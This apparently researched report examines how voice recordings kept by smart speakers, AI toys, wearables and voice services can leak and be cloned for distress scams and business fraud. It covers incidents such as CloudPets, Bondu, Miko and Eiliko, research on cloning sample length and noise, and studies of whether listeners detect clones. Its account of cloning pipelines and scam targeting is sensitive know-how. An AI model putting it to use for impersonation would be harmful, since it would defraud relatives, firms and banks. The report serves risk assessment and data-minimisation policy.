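# Voice recordings leaked from AI devices: the fraud they can enable and who pays for it

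## How a stored voice can become someone else's loss

Voice devices are products that send or store what people say to them, such as smart speakers, AI toys, wearables and voice apps. Some of the firms behind them keep the audio after the product has answered. A criminal who gets that audio may be able to clone the voice (generate new speech that sounds like the same person) and use the clone to trick a relative, an employer or a bank into sending money.

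Suppose a student named Ruth has a smart speaker in her room, which she uses to check the weather, set alarms and call her father. The maker keeps the recordings to improve its speech recognition. Two years later an intruder copies them, along with account details and contact numbers, and sells the files. The buyer runs a clip of Ruth's voice through a cloning program, types a few sentences and telephones her father. He hears what sounds like Ruth, crying and saying that she has crashed a car and needs £4,000 for a lawyer by the end of the day. He transfers the money. Ruth herself loses no money, and her father never owned a smart speaker or agreed to the maker's terms. The maker could have deleted the audio on the day she spoke, and it may never learn of the transfer.

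Any of these steps can fail. The clip may be too noisy to clone, or the father may hang up and call Ruth back. The criminal may also have taken her voice from a video she posted online, in which case deleting the device's recordings would not have prevented the loss.

### What happens to a spoken request

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) divide a voice request into nine steps, starting and ending with the device on standby.

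On standby, the device keeps its microphone on and holds a few seconds of sound in a temporary buffer, which it checks for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". (Some devices have a button instead.) This check runs on the device itself, which sends no audio until the software finds a match. The software scores how likely the sound is to be the wake word and treats any score above a threshold as a match. Raising the threshold makes the device more likely to miss the wake word, while lowering it makes the device more likely to start transmitting when nobody has said it.

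According to the EDPB, developers tend to set a low threshold for detecting the wake word on the device and run a stricter check on their servers. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe such a check. If the server does not also detect the wake word, it stops processing the audio and ends the stream. By then some sound has already left the home, and the recordings in a customer's account can include audio from these "false wakes".

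Once the product is awake, it sends the request to the maker's servers while the person is still talking. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into text. Other software identifies what the person wants and the relevant details, so a question about tomorrow's weather in Leeds becomes a weather query with a place and a date. If an outside app handles the request, its developer usually receives that query, not the audio. The server then composes a reply, a speech synthesiser reads it out, and the product returns to standby.

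The service needs the audio until it has recognised the words, and perhaps the speaker, but the rest of the nine steps do not depend on it. Retention, or keeping recordings after the request has been answered, is therefore a separate decision, and makers decide it differently. Apple undertakes in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* not to store the audio of requests to its assistant Siri unless the user opts in, although it does store transcripts. Google similarly collects transcripts from Gemini for Home, its household assistant, and also collects recordings if the user has turned on a setting for them. Amazon lets customers choose between saving no recordings and having them deleted after a set period.

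Recordings can leave a product even if it can process speech itself. On-device processing turns speech into text or commands on the product, so the audio need not leave it. Some of Amazon's Echo speakers can switch on a light this way when the internet is down, but they send the recording to the cloud when the connection returns.

The recorded voice may also belong to someone who never bought the product. Guests can use a host's speaker, and a microphone can pick up people talking in the background. Some assistants keep the microphone open after a reply so that the user can ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa sometimes treats a remark to another person in the room as a follow-up.

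### Recording, transcript and voiceprint

What a leak gives away depends on the form in which the maker kept the speech.

An audio recording contains the speaker's words and clues to their age and sex. Background noise may also reveal where they were. The EDPB warns that removing the name from the file does little to hide the speaker's identity, because both the sound of a voice and what a person talks about can identify them. For fraud, the most important use of a recording is as reference audio, the sample a program uses to clone a voice.

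Nobody can clone a voice from a transcript, but a transcript can help with the rest of the scam. People mention names, appointments and travel plans to their devices, and a caller who knows that a woman is in Spain this week can tell her father a more convincing story. Other data sent with a request can also be useful. Apple says a device may send contact names and relationships, such as "my dad", to help Siri understand its user, though the company links them to a random identifier rather than the customer's account.

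A voiceprint, or speaker embedding, is a set of numbers that software computes from speech to identify the speaker. A product that recognises members of a household makes a voiceprint for each of them when they enrol. When somebody speaks, it computes a new one and compares it with those on file, which gives only the likelihood of a match. ISCA SIG-SPSC's *Comments to the EDPB Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants*, written by speech-security researchers, disputes the idea of a fixed "speaker template" because recognition relies on a probabilistic model of how a person's voice features vary and combine. Amazon stores its voiceprints, which it calls voice IDs, in the cloud, whereas the EDPB recommends keeping voiceprints on the device.

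A voiceprint contains no words and cannot be played as audio, but a thief with compatible software could use one to check whether an anonymous recording comes from the same person. It might also help with cloning, because many cloning systems work from the same kind of numbers, called a speaker embedding. YourTTS, the system used for the experiments in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), can produce speech in the voice of a person absent from its training data, given only the speaker embedding of one utterance. A voiceprint from a smart speaker probably would not work directly in such a system, because different programs compute different numbers from the same voice. A leaked voiceprint therefore seems less dangerous than a leaked recording, though not harmless.

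Anyone who has a recording can make a transcript and a voiceprint from it in moments, so a firm that deletes its transcripts but keeps the audio has removed nothing a thief couldn't rebuild. Keeping only the transcripts would prevent a thief from getting the voice itself.

### How a program clones a voice

Cloning programs separate how a person sounds from what the person said. In the usual design, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), a speaker encoder reduces a short recording to numbers that capture what is distinctive about the voice. The user types the words to be spoken. An acoustic model combines this text with the numbers to work out how the speech should sound, and a vocoder turns the result into audio. A short sample can be enough because the acoustic model has already learned from other speakers how speech works in general,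 so the sample only has to supply what is distinctive about this voice. The earliest methods lacked this prior training and required a large collection of recordings from each person. Some current systems need no transcript of the sample. The encoder in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), for example, turns untranscribed audio of varying length into a fixed-size set of numbers, and the system can then speak in that voice in another language. In a related technique, voice conversion, someone speaks instead of typing, and the software changes the sound of the voice while keeping the words.

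### Who is involved

Six parties appear in the chain, although one firm or person can fill more than one place.

- The device maker runs the service and decides what to keep. This may be more than one company. The EDPB distinguishes the provider that designs an assistant from the manufacturer that builds it into a product, so a toy company may sell the toy while another firm holds the recordings.
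- The speaker is the person whose voice the product recorded and the criminal cloned.
- The payer is the person or firm that the clone deceives and that sends the money.
- The payment firm, such as a bank or a money-transfer service, moves the money and may have a chance to stop it.
- The cloning service supplies the software that generates the voice. If the criminal runs a freely available model on a private computer, there is no such service to hold to account.
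- The criminal may be several people who never meet, since one can steal the recordings, another sell them and a third make the call.

The person whose voice is cloned is usually not the person who pays. In a distress scam, a caller imitates a relative in an emergency and asks for money, and the person who answers the phone pays. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a firm to send money, sometimes backing up the email with a phone call in the executive's cloned voice, and the firm pays. The person whose voice is cloned comes closest to being the one who pays when a criminal uses the clone to get past a bank's voice check, because the money leaves that person's account even though the bank was the one deceived.

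The split matters because the account holder has most of the controls over stored speech. Ruth could have changed a setting, deleted her history or bought a different product, but her father could do none of this and had no reason to think about it until the phone rang. A guest whose voice was stored has little more control than he did.

### Why the loss may be an externality

In economics, a negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and receive no compensation. The standard example is pollution. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses it to distinguish private cost, which the producer pays, from social cost, which also includes the harm to everyone else. In an invented example, smoke from a factory does £30,000 of damage a year to nearby houses, and a filter costing £10,000 a year would prevent it. Without the filter, the factory's owner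 saves £10,000 and the neighbours lose £30,000. If the owner had to pay for the damage, the filter would be the cheaper choice. The owner would then have internalised the cost, which means bearing it and therefore taking it into account when deciding.

A tax equal to the harm could bring this about. In principle, a private bargain in which the neighbours pay the factory to produce less smoke could too. Helbling notes that such bargains need clear property rights, low transaction costs and good information on both sides. Ruth's father could not have made one, because he did not know the recordings existed and the maker could not have known in advance that he would be the one to lose money.

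The maker of an AI device gains from keeping voice recordings, while other people may bear the loss if those recordings leak. Amazon uses recordings to train its models, personalise the service and build the voiceprints behind voice ID, which stops working if the customer chooses to save no recordings. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* also lists training generative AI models among the uses of saved activity. If a leak later helps a criminal defraud somebody's parent, the maker does not automatically pay for the loss.

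Storing voice recordings may not impose a net cost on people other than the device's maker. The recordings would have to make fraud more likely or more costly than it would otherwise be, and a criminal who can find plenty of public video of a victim may not need a stolen recording. The maker may already bear part of the cost through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Other people also get some of the benefit. Amazon argues that Alexa needs real requests from a wide range of customers to cope with different accents and dialects, and a customer with an unusual accent gains from other people's recordings. A sound estimate would have to count that gain as well as the fraud.

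### The questions to answer, in order

Someone who has to assess a product's stored voice data and choose a design or rule in response can ask these questions in order. An early answer sometimes makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. What does the product keep, in what form and for how long, and have stores like it leaked before? If the maker keeps neither audio nor voiceprints, a leak gives a criminal no voice to clone.
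2. Could a criminal make a convincing clone from what would leak? A two-word command shouted over a television is poorer material than a long story told to a toy.
3. How much money do cloned-voice scams take, and from whom?
4. Can anyone show that a particular scam used data from a particular leak? This is the problem of attribution. Where nobody can solve it, the payer has little to take to court and the assessor has to work with probabilities.
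5. Who is still out of pocket after banks, insurers and courts have moved the loss around?
6. How much of that loss does retention add, given the other places where a criminal could find the same voice, and what is retention worth to the maker and its customers?
7. Which designs would leave less to steal, and what would the service lose? The general principle here is data minimisation: collecting and keeping no more data than the service needs.
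8. Which rules would lead a firm to adopt such a design when its own accounts give it no reason to?

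## Taking stock of what is kept and what has leaked

A voice product can leave data in several places. The audio may sit in a cloud folder, the transcripts in a database and the customer's contacts in an account system, while developers work on copies of all three in a test system. Each store can leak separately, and a criminal would get something different from each. An assessor should list each store, including any that other firms run for the maker.

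### What to record about each store

The inventory needs five entries per store.

- The form of the data. This may be audio, transcripts, voiceprints or profiles that a firm compiles from what people say. For audio, the entry should state whose voice it is, because some files may hold only the product's own replies.
- Seconds of speech per speaker. A total in gigabytes or files gives little idea of this. The entry should have a typical figure and a figure for the people with the most speech on file, and should count guests and bystanders as well as customers.
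- Links to a person. These include names, phone numbers, relatives and identity documents. A detail in another store still counts if a customer number or file address leads from one to the other. A distress scam needs a link between the speaker and someone who would pay to help them.
- Time on file. This depends on when the clock starts, and on whether deletion reaches backups and suppliers' systems.
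- Who can open it. Staff, contractors and suppliers belong here, as does the whole internet if the store has no login. The entry should also note whether an access log would reveal an intruder.

In letters to two toy makers in February 2026, US senators asked questions of this kind. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Bondu how long it keeps transcripts and why, whether other companies hold any of the data, how many employees can open it, and whether Bondu can recover data it has deleted (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked Miko how it removes a child's data from backups, logs and third-party systems (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

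They also asked about Miko's privacy policy, which allows the company to store biometric data (measurements that can identify a person, such as a voiceprint) for up to three years after the customer last used the product. Under a rule like that, each use restarts the three-year period, so if a child plays with the robot for four years, the company could hold data that is seven years old.

How long a maker keeps recordings also determines how much speech a thief can get in a single breach. If Ruth talks to her smart speaker for 30 seconds a day, a maker that deletes audio after a week holds three and a half minutes of her voice, and one that deletes it after three years holds about nine hours. Either amount could be enough to clone her voice, so weekly deletion may give Ruth little protection while she uses the speaker. It protects former customers better. If Ruth gives the speaker away, the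 first maker has none of her voice a week later, while the second still has some almost three years later.

### Seven incidents

The first four incidents in the table involve toys. The other three involve voice services, not devices. People spoke on the phone, in an app or in a video interview, and a company stored the result.

| Incident | Data involved | Customers' or users' voices? |
|---|---|---|
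| CloudPets, cuddly toys that carry voice messages (2017) | About 2.2 million recordings and 820,000 user records, with children's names, birthdays and relatives | Yes, both children and parents |
| Bondu, an AI toy (January 2026) | More than 50,000 transcripts, with children's names, birth dates and family members' names | No |
| Miko, an AI robot (February 2026) | Thousands of the toy's spoken replies, some with children's names | No, only the toy's voice |
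| Eiliko, a robot companion (October 2026) | 13 million conversations from 68,000 robots, personal profiles, photographs and some short recordings | Yes, in some files |
| Hello Gym, a phone service for gyms; not a device (September 2025) | About 1.6 million calls and voicemails | Yes |
| Abceed, an English-learning app; not a device (March 2026) | About 46 million audio files | Yes, where the files are of learners speaking |
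| Mercor, a recruitment firm; not a device (2026) | Reportedly about 3 TB of video and identity files, plus candidate records and source code | Yes, in interviews |

None of these totals gives the seconds of speech per person. The CloudPets figures come closest, averaging fewer than three recordings per account, though some families must have sent far more than others.

### How strangers could reach the recordings

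CloudPets toys let a child and a parent swap voice messages through a phone app, and each message was stored online as an audio file. Around the turn of 2017, anyone could open the company's account database without a password, and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, had indexed it. In *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*, Troy Hunt worked out how someone could use that database to reach the recordings.

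The database held references to 2,182,337 audio files, which were stored separately on Amazon's cloud service. That store didn't require a login either, so anyone with a file's address could play it. Hunt tested this by leaving a message for a customer who had agreed to help, then looking at how the app fetched it.

Attackers could also reach the recordings through the app. CloudPets had scrambled its customers' passwords with bcrypt, a method that makes guessing slow, but it accepted single-letter passwords, and its own tutorial used "qwe". Hunt tried a few common passwords against the leaked data and quickly cracked many customers' passwords. Anyone else with the data could have done the same, logged in as a parent and played the messages.

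Spiral Toys, which owned the brand, answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether anyone had stolen voice recordings. Hunt suspected that this meant only that the audio was not in the open database. An inventory would have made it obvious that anyone with an audio file's address could open it, and that the database containing those addresses had no password. The database was also a copy that should not have existed. Hunt found two such copies, labelled "staging" and "test", each almost 10 gigabytes and full of real customers' data.

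The clips that customers let Hunt hear were short. In one, a small girl told her parents that she loved them, and in another she sang. But each child's profile gave a name, a photograph, a day and month of birth, and the relatives who could send messages, such as a grandmother or an uncle. That is close to a list of targets for somebody planning a distress scam. The same store held messages from the parents, whose voices stay recognisable for much longer than a four-year-old's.

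Nine years later another toy maker had a similar problem. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, a technology news site, with the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko robot. A reporter bought one, talked to it for ten minutes and asked whether it shared what it heard. The robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

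Most of this was text, but Energize Lab had also put short audio recordings at public web addresses. They included brief commands to the robots and a longer recording with a baby crying in the background. The 13 million figure is the number of conversations, and far fewer may have surviving audio.

The profiles may be more useful to a fraudster than the audio. Energize Lab's software analysed the conversations and recorded people's ages, occupations, relationships and personalities next to their email addresses. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and empathetic, and noted that she felt isolated and had difficulty trusting her family. A criminal could search such a database for people likely to fall for a scam, then get the voice to use in it from another source.

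### When only the words were open

Bondu's access control failed about as badly as CloudPets'. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) describes how he and another researcher, Joel Margolis, looked into the toy after a neighbour asked whether it was safe for her children. After about half an hour, Margolis noticed the address of a company website in the technical headers that Bondu's service sent to browsers. Anyone with a Google account could use the site's "Login with Google" button to reach the console that Bondu's staff used to run the service.

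The console showed the transcript of every conversation any child had had with the toy. It also showed each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, the names of family members, and the goals parents had set. A separate fault let the researchers fetch a child's profile by guessing its ID number. The researchers did not list audio among the things they could open. Thacker notes that Bondu kept recordings in a separate store and deleted them automatically after a set period.

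Besides deletion, the children were protected because the console did not lead to the store, which presumably still held the most recent recordings on any given day. At CloudPets, by contrast, the database led straight to the audio. Deletion limited how much a worse fault could have exposed.

The Miko leak did include audio, but the voice was the toy's, so a criminal could not use it to impersonate a person. Staff of Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot and found what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies, going back to December 2025, at a publicly accessible address. The replies still revealed one side of thousands of conversations. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, reports that they often included names and details of what the children had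 talked about, and that Miko took the files down after it received the senators' letter.

Miko denies that there was a breach and says it stores no children's voices. A firm can truthfully deny a break-in if the files were public. The claim about children's voices is harder to check from outside. Miko's privacy policy permits it to keep biometric data for years, but that does not prove it has done so. A line-by-line inventory of the data Miko holds would be better evidence than either the policy or the denial.

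CloudPets, Eiliko, Bondu and Miko all had weak or missing access controls, but only the failures at CloudPets and Eiliko exposed users' voices. The difference was in what data the exposed systems held. Four toys are too few to show how often such failures expose voices, but they show that a maker can get its security badly wrong without exposing anyone's voice.

The children at Bondu were still at risk. Hassan warned that identity thieves could use their details to open accounts or take out loans, which a child might discover only as an adult. Hassan also warned that someone could use the private chats to lure a child into danger. A scammer could also use details from the transcripts to make up the story for a voice scam.

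### Voice services that are not devices

Companies that don't make AI devices can hold recordings that are better for voice cloning than those from a smart speaker. People speak in full sentences to a receptionist or an interviewer, and they usually give their names.

In September 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported an open database of about 1.6 million recorded calls and voicemails belonging to Hello Gym, which handles phone calls for gyms. A voicemail can be close to ideal for a thief because callers tend to give their name and number.

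The Abceed figure, about 46 million audio files, is much larger than the Hello Gym figure and much harder to interpret, because a language app may store recorded lessons as well as learners' answers, and an answer may be a single word. To compare the two, an assessor would need to know how many Abceed files contain a learner's voice, how many learners there are and how long each one speaks.

Mercor recruits specialists who help to train AI systems. It interviews applicants on video and collects their identity documents. A complaint in one of the lawsuits over the 2026 theft of Mercor's data, citing public reports, describes about 3 terabytes of video and identity files, 211 gigabytes of candidate records, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data, a little over 4 terabytes in total. Headlines wrongly described all 4 terabytes as voice samples.

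The mistake greatly changes the estimated amount of speech. Audio compressed to 128 kilobits per second takes up about 58 megabytes an hour, so 4 TB would hold nearly 70,000 hours. Interview video might take up a gigabyte an hour, so 3 TB would hold at most 3,000 hours, and fewer after subtracting the identity documents.

For individual applicants, though, the leak may be worse than the headline suggests. A voice sample without a name is of limited use to a criminal, but an interview recording provides several minutes of clear speech and video of the applicant's face, and the matching passport or driving licence adds a verified name and date of birth.

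Mercor has confirmed less than the complaint alleges. It said it was one of thousands of companies affected by a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. In its statement, Mercor confirmed a security incident, but not the group's account of how much data it had taken or what the files contained.

### Exposure and theft

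The Bondu, Miko and Eiliko cases are known exposures, in which researchers or Senate staff found that strangers could open the data. In a theft, someone with bad intentions copies it. An estimate of fraud can therefore assume that criminals have stolen data, but has to allow for the chance that they never found exposed data. They are more likely to have found it the longer the store was open and the easier it was to find.

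Bondu's case is among the more reassuring. The company took its console offline ten minutes after Margolis emailed his report. It then checked its access logs and told the researchers that nobody else had got in. Outsiders cannot verify that, and Hassan asked the company how it knew.

The CloudPets exposure became a theft within about two weeks. Shodan first recorded the open databases on 25 December 2016. By 7 January someone had deleted them and left a new database called "PLEASE_READ", a name that extortionists were then using for ransom notes. Two more notes appeared the next day. During those two weeks, two people who had independently found the data tried four times in all to warn the company or its hosting provider, and got no reply. Hunt first heard of the leak when someone who moved in circles that trade stolen data sent him about 583,000 of the user records.

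People certainly copied the CloudPets accounts, but it is unknown whether anyone also downloaded the recordings in bulk. Hunt thought it a safe bet that someone had. It would have been easy, and at least some of the people who found the database had seen the table of voice messages. But no one has publicly produced a large collection of the audio, so an assessor should count it as probably accessible to criminals rather than already in their possession.

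Customers may not find out whether their data has leaked. A man in a security class Hunt was teaching had opened a CloudPets account on Christmas Day, when his daughter got the toy. His record was in the leaked data, but he had heard nothing from the company.

### Staff, contractors and the large makers

There is no well-known mass theft of audio from Amazon, Apple, Google or Meta. This is some evidence that none has happened, because these firms hold far more speech than any toy company and have been attractive targets for years. It is not proof, since a firm may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The documented problems at these firms mostly involve devices that recorded when they should not have and people to whom the firms gave access to the audio.

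In the best-known leak, a contractor for Google gave Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS, which reported in July 2019 that it had listened to more than a thousand of them. In 153 of those recordings, nobody had given the wake command. The contractor was one of the reviewers Google used to check how well its software understood speech. Google had removed account names from what reviewers heard, but the journalists could still identify some of the speakers from addresses and other details in the clips. Apple, whose contractors had been listening to Siri recordings, adopted its opt-in rule that summer.

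Human review continues in newer products. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reports that in March contractors in Nairobi described being paid to study hours of footage from Meta's glasses. They were labelling it to train Meta's computer vision systems, and some of it showed people undressing or having sex. The contractors had authorised access, and there is no sign that they passed anything on. Still, more people, at another company and in another country, can see and perhaps hear what a customer's glasses recorded.

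At a small firm, the entry for staff may simply cover everyone. Bondu's website said that only "authorized core team members" who needed personal data could see it, but Thacker learned that the whole team shared the customer support work, so everyone had access. Both statements can be true, so it makes sense to ask how many people have access. Thacker adds that criminals often target support staff. They have tricked or bribed phone company employees into handing over customers' phone numbers, and a support worker who can open recordings would be worth the same effort.

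Stored recordings can also include speech that the maker did not intend to collect. In October 2026 an owner of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses found that the Meta AI app had saved conversations with other people as audio and text, although nobody had said "Hey Meta". This happened on three pairs after a software update, and other owners reported the same problem. Meta said it had resolved the issue but gave no cause, according to TechSpot. An assessor who had read only the product's specification would have written "requests to the assistant" in the inventory. Listening to a sample of the stored files, with the customers' permission, would have revealed the other conversations.

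Wearables increase how much of other people's speech is recorded, as the title of *My Apple Watch Recorded Other Peoples’ Conversations* (Cox, 2026) suggests. A smart speaker records a few seconds at a time from the people in one home, while some of the new wearables listen all day, wherever the wearer goes. *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists several that appeared in autumn 2026. Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse record, transcribe and analyse the wearer's day. The Apple Watch Series 12 can take notes in the background, summarise conversations and retrieve the last 15 seconds of talk as text.

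Сизов points out that some of these products interpret speech continuously without storing the original sound. Of two pins that look alike and pick up the same conversations, one can therefore keep hours of a colleague's voice and the other only a page of notes, and the colleague cannot tell which is which.

A stranger who can switch on a product's microphone can make a recording even if the product stores no audio. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Azdoufal, the researcher who later examined Eiliko, had gained control of nearly 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. The maker's servers treated him as the owner of all of them, so he could watch through their cameras and turn on their microphones. He reported the fault instead of using it. Bondu's console posed a similar but smaller risk, because it let visitors update the software on the toys, although Thacker says there was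 no way to listen through them. Deleting old recordings doesn't stop an intruder from making new ones, so the inventory should also list each live microphone and everyone who can turn it on.

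## Judging whether a leaked recording could be used to impersonate someone

To impersonate someone with leaked data, a thief needs enough of that person's speech, recorded clearly enough for a program to pick out what is distinctive about the voice. The thief also has to know whose voice it is and whom to call. An assessor can check each store in the inventory for these four conditions. Too little speech or a bad recording leads to a poor clone. If no name or contact is attached to the recording, the thief has no way to use even an excellent clone.

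### Enough speech from one person

Older systems required retraining the speech model for each new voice. The model learned a voice by adjusting its internal settings, so it needed examples of all the sounds it would later produce, often hours of studio recordings. Even a lightweight version of this approach needed about 100 set sentences, according to *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* (Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues, 2026).

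Newer voice-cloning models are already trained on other speakers, so they don't need retraining to copy a new voice. They take a short sample of that voice as input, along with the text to be spoken. In *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) call this "zero-shot" cloning and use "few-shot" for retraining on a few seconds to five minutes of speech.

Large leaks are more valuable to thieves now that cloning a voice doesn't require a separate round of training. Previously, a thief with 50,000 voices would have had to pick a few to clone. Cloning one more voice now takes little extra work, and finding the right person to call may take longer.

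Researchers usually judge a cloned voice by a similarity score, which compares its voiceprint with that of a real recording. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports an average score of 0.66 for two real recordings of the same person and 0.09 for recordings of two different people. Recent figures for how much audio is needed to clone a voice range from a few seconds to about half a minute.

- In February 2026, Jin, Liao and colleagues, in *RVCBench*, compared 18 cloning systems. Similarity rose quickly until the sample reached roughly 8 to 12 seconds, and more slowly after that. The stronger systems went on improving with longer samples.
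- In August 2026, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reported that similarity levelled off at about 4 seconds and dropped sharply below 2.
- In November 2026, *Compact Text-to-Speech through Shared Text-Aware Reference Encoding and Generation* reported average scores for 30 speakers of 0.378 with 3 seconds of speech, 0.448 with 6, 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. The system also had a voiceprint taken from the full 24 seconds in every case, so a thief with only 3 seconds would probably do worse than the first figure suggests.

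These studies used different systems and measures, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

A request such as "set an alarm for seven" lasts perhaps two seconds, which is poor material by any of these figures. But a thief who has one of Ruth's commands may well have hundreds, so the inventory counts seconds per speaker. The assessor should also look at the longest clips, because a toy that prompts a child to tell a story, or a wearable that records all day, can easily collect half a minute of speech from one person.

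### Clean enough sound

Much cloning research uses speech recorded close to a good microphone, whereas a smart speaker may record its owner from across the kitchen. *VocalBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, simulates how such conditions degrade speech. Distance weakens the voice and removes some of its higher frequencies, and echoes in a closed room make sounds overlap. A poor microphone distorts loud speech, and a bad connection loses pieces of it.

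A recording with background noise can still be used to clone a voice. When Jin and colleagues added sounds such as a car or a cafeteria to the voice samples, about half the systems still got the words right nearly as often as before, though many reproduced the voice less faithfully. Other people's voices did more consistent damage. Every system tested got worse as a competing speaker got louder, presumably because the program can't separate the voice to be copied from the other one. A command recorded while other people are talking is therefore worse material for an impersonator than one recorded over a dishwasher.

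Newer systems cope better with poor sound. *Freely Controllable and Highly Robust Speech Synthesis with Multi-Stage Training Paradigm* (2026) reports similarity scores of 76% for voices cloned from samples with background noise and 74% for those cloned from samples with room echo. An established commercial system scored 67% and 62% on the same samples. The scores compare each clone with the poor recording it came from, not with a clean recording of the same person, so they may overstate how closely the clone matches the person's voice. Even so, an assessor shouldn't rely on background noise to prevent impersonation throughout the years that a device maker might keep the audio.

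### A known identity and a person to call

The person speaking in a recording may not be the account holder. Ruth's smart speaker also picks up her flatmates and their guests, and a thief who clones one of their voices by mistake is unlikely to fool her father. Products that recognise each household member's voice make the thief's job easier if they label each recording with that person's name. Without labels, the thief can look for clues in what people say, or use one identified clip to find others in the same voice.

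In a distress scam, the caller most needs to know whom to call, and a phone number saved under "Dad" provides that. In business email compromise, the equivalent details are a job title and the name of a colleague who can make payments. These details are seldom in the audio file itself but often in the account it belongs to.

### Whether listeners notice

Even if a recording passes all four tests, the clone still has to convince whoever answers the phone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, each from recordings of just two prompts, and then ran two experiments with 604 listeners in total.

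In one experiment, 304 people who had not been told that some voices were artificial heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real and came from the same person, the typical (median) listener answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the typical listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. For real recordings of two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

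In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected a much larger set of judgments, 124,876 from 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two real recordings of the same person and 26% for real recordings of different people. Even the real pairs reached only 69% because people sound different from one interview to the next, so the clones did only ten points worse than the people they imitated.

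Listeners may be unable to pick out clones even when they know some of the voices are artificial. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each. Their 50 listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had cleaned up both sets of recordings, removing breaths and background noise that might have helped listeners tell them apart.

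Other results vary with the voices and the task. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people could tell real voices from artificial ones significantly better than chance. But the 22 listeners in a study by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), *Can You Tell It's AI?*, got only 37.5% of scam-style clips right. That study used generic AI voices instead of clones, and its real voices came from two people reading a script, whom listeners often mistook for machines. It is too small and too unusual to support a general error rate. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech But Does Not Improve Behavioral Discrimination* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

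For a distress scam, the question about identity is more relevant than the one about AI, because Ruth's father, if he questions the voice at all, will wonder whether it is Ruth's rather than whether it is synthetic.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments reproduced a scam call, and the differences do not all point the same way.

Real calls differ from these studies in several ways that make them more dangerous. The listeners in the studies only had to listen, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to pay less attention to the voice in real life, which would make them easier to fool. A father who thinks his daughter is in a police station has little attention to spare. He also expects a bad line. Jin and colleagues found that a simulated phone connection distorted cloned speech more than most of the other processing they tried, but phone lines distort real voices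 too, so he may blame anything odd on the connection or on her crying.

He has known Ruth's voice all her life, which gives him an advantage over most listeners in the experiments, who didn't know the people they heard. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people match unfamiliar voices much less accurately than they recognise familiar ones. The same research found that listeners who know a speaker are more willing to accept two different-sounding recordings as the same person. That usually makes them more accurate, but might also lead a parent to excuse the flaws in a clone.

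On a live call, the software also has to answer questions and sound upset in the right places. In tests by Jin and colleagues, cloning systems matched the emotion of the words less well in scam scripts than in ordinary sentences, according to an AI model that scored them. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, and they suggest asking open-ended questions to draw the caller into a longer conversation. Their evidence is provisional because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer.

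The experiments therefore don't show how often scams would succeed. Multiplying the number of leaked voices by 80% would estimate how many clones could pass for the speaker in a quiet listening test, not how many people would send money.

### Devices that recognise their owner

A criminal may also use a cloned voice to try to get past a machine's voice recognition. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues tested three home devices that can learn their owner's voice: an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini. They worked in a quiet living room, within a metre of each device, and made increasingly sensitive requests, from playing music to giving out personal details and making calls or purchases.

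Before any voice was registered on the devices, the Apple device revealed nothing. The Amazon device made a purchase and revealed the home address, and the Google device revealed personal information about the owner and their contacts. These details are useful to a scammer looking for someone to call.

Once the owner's voice was registered, all three devices checked for it only in the wake word. If the owner said "Alexa" and somebody else then asked for something private, the device treated the request as the owner's. A stranger who said the wake word could get only harmless things, such as music.

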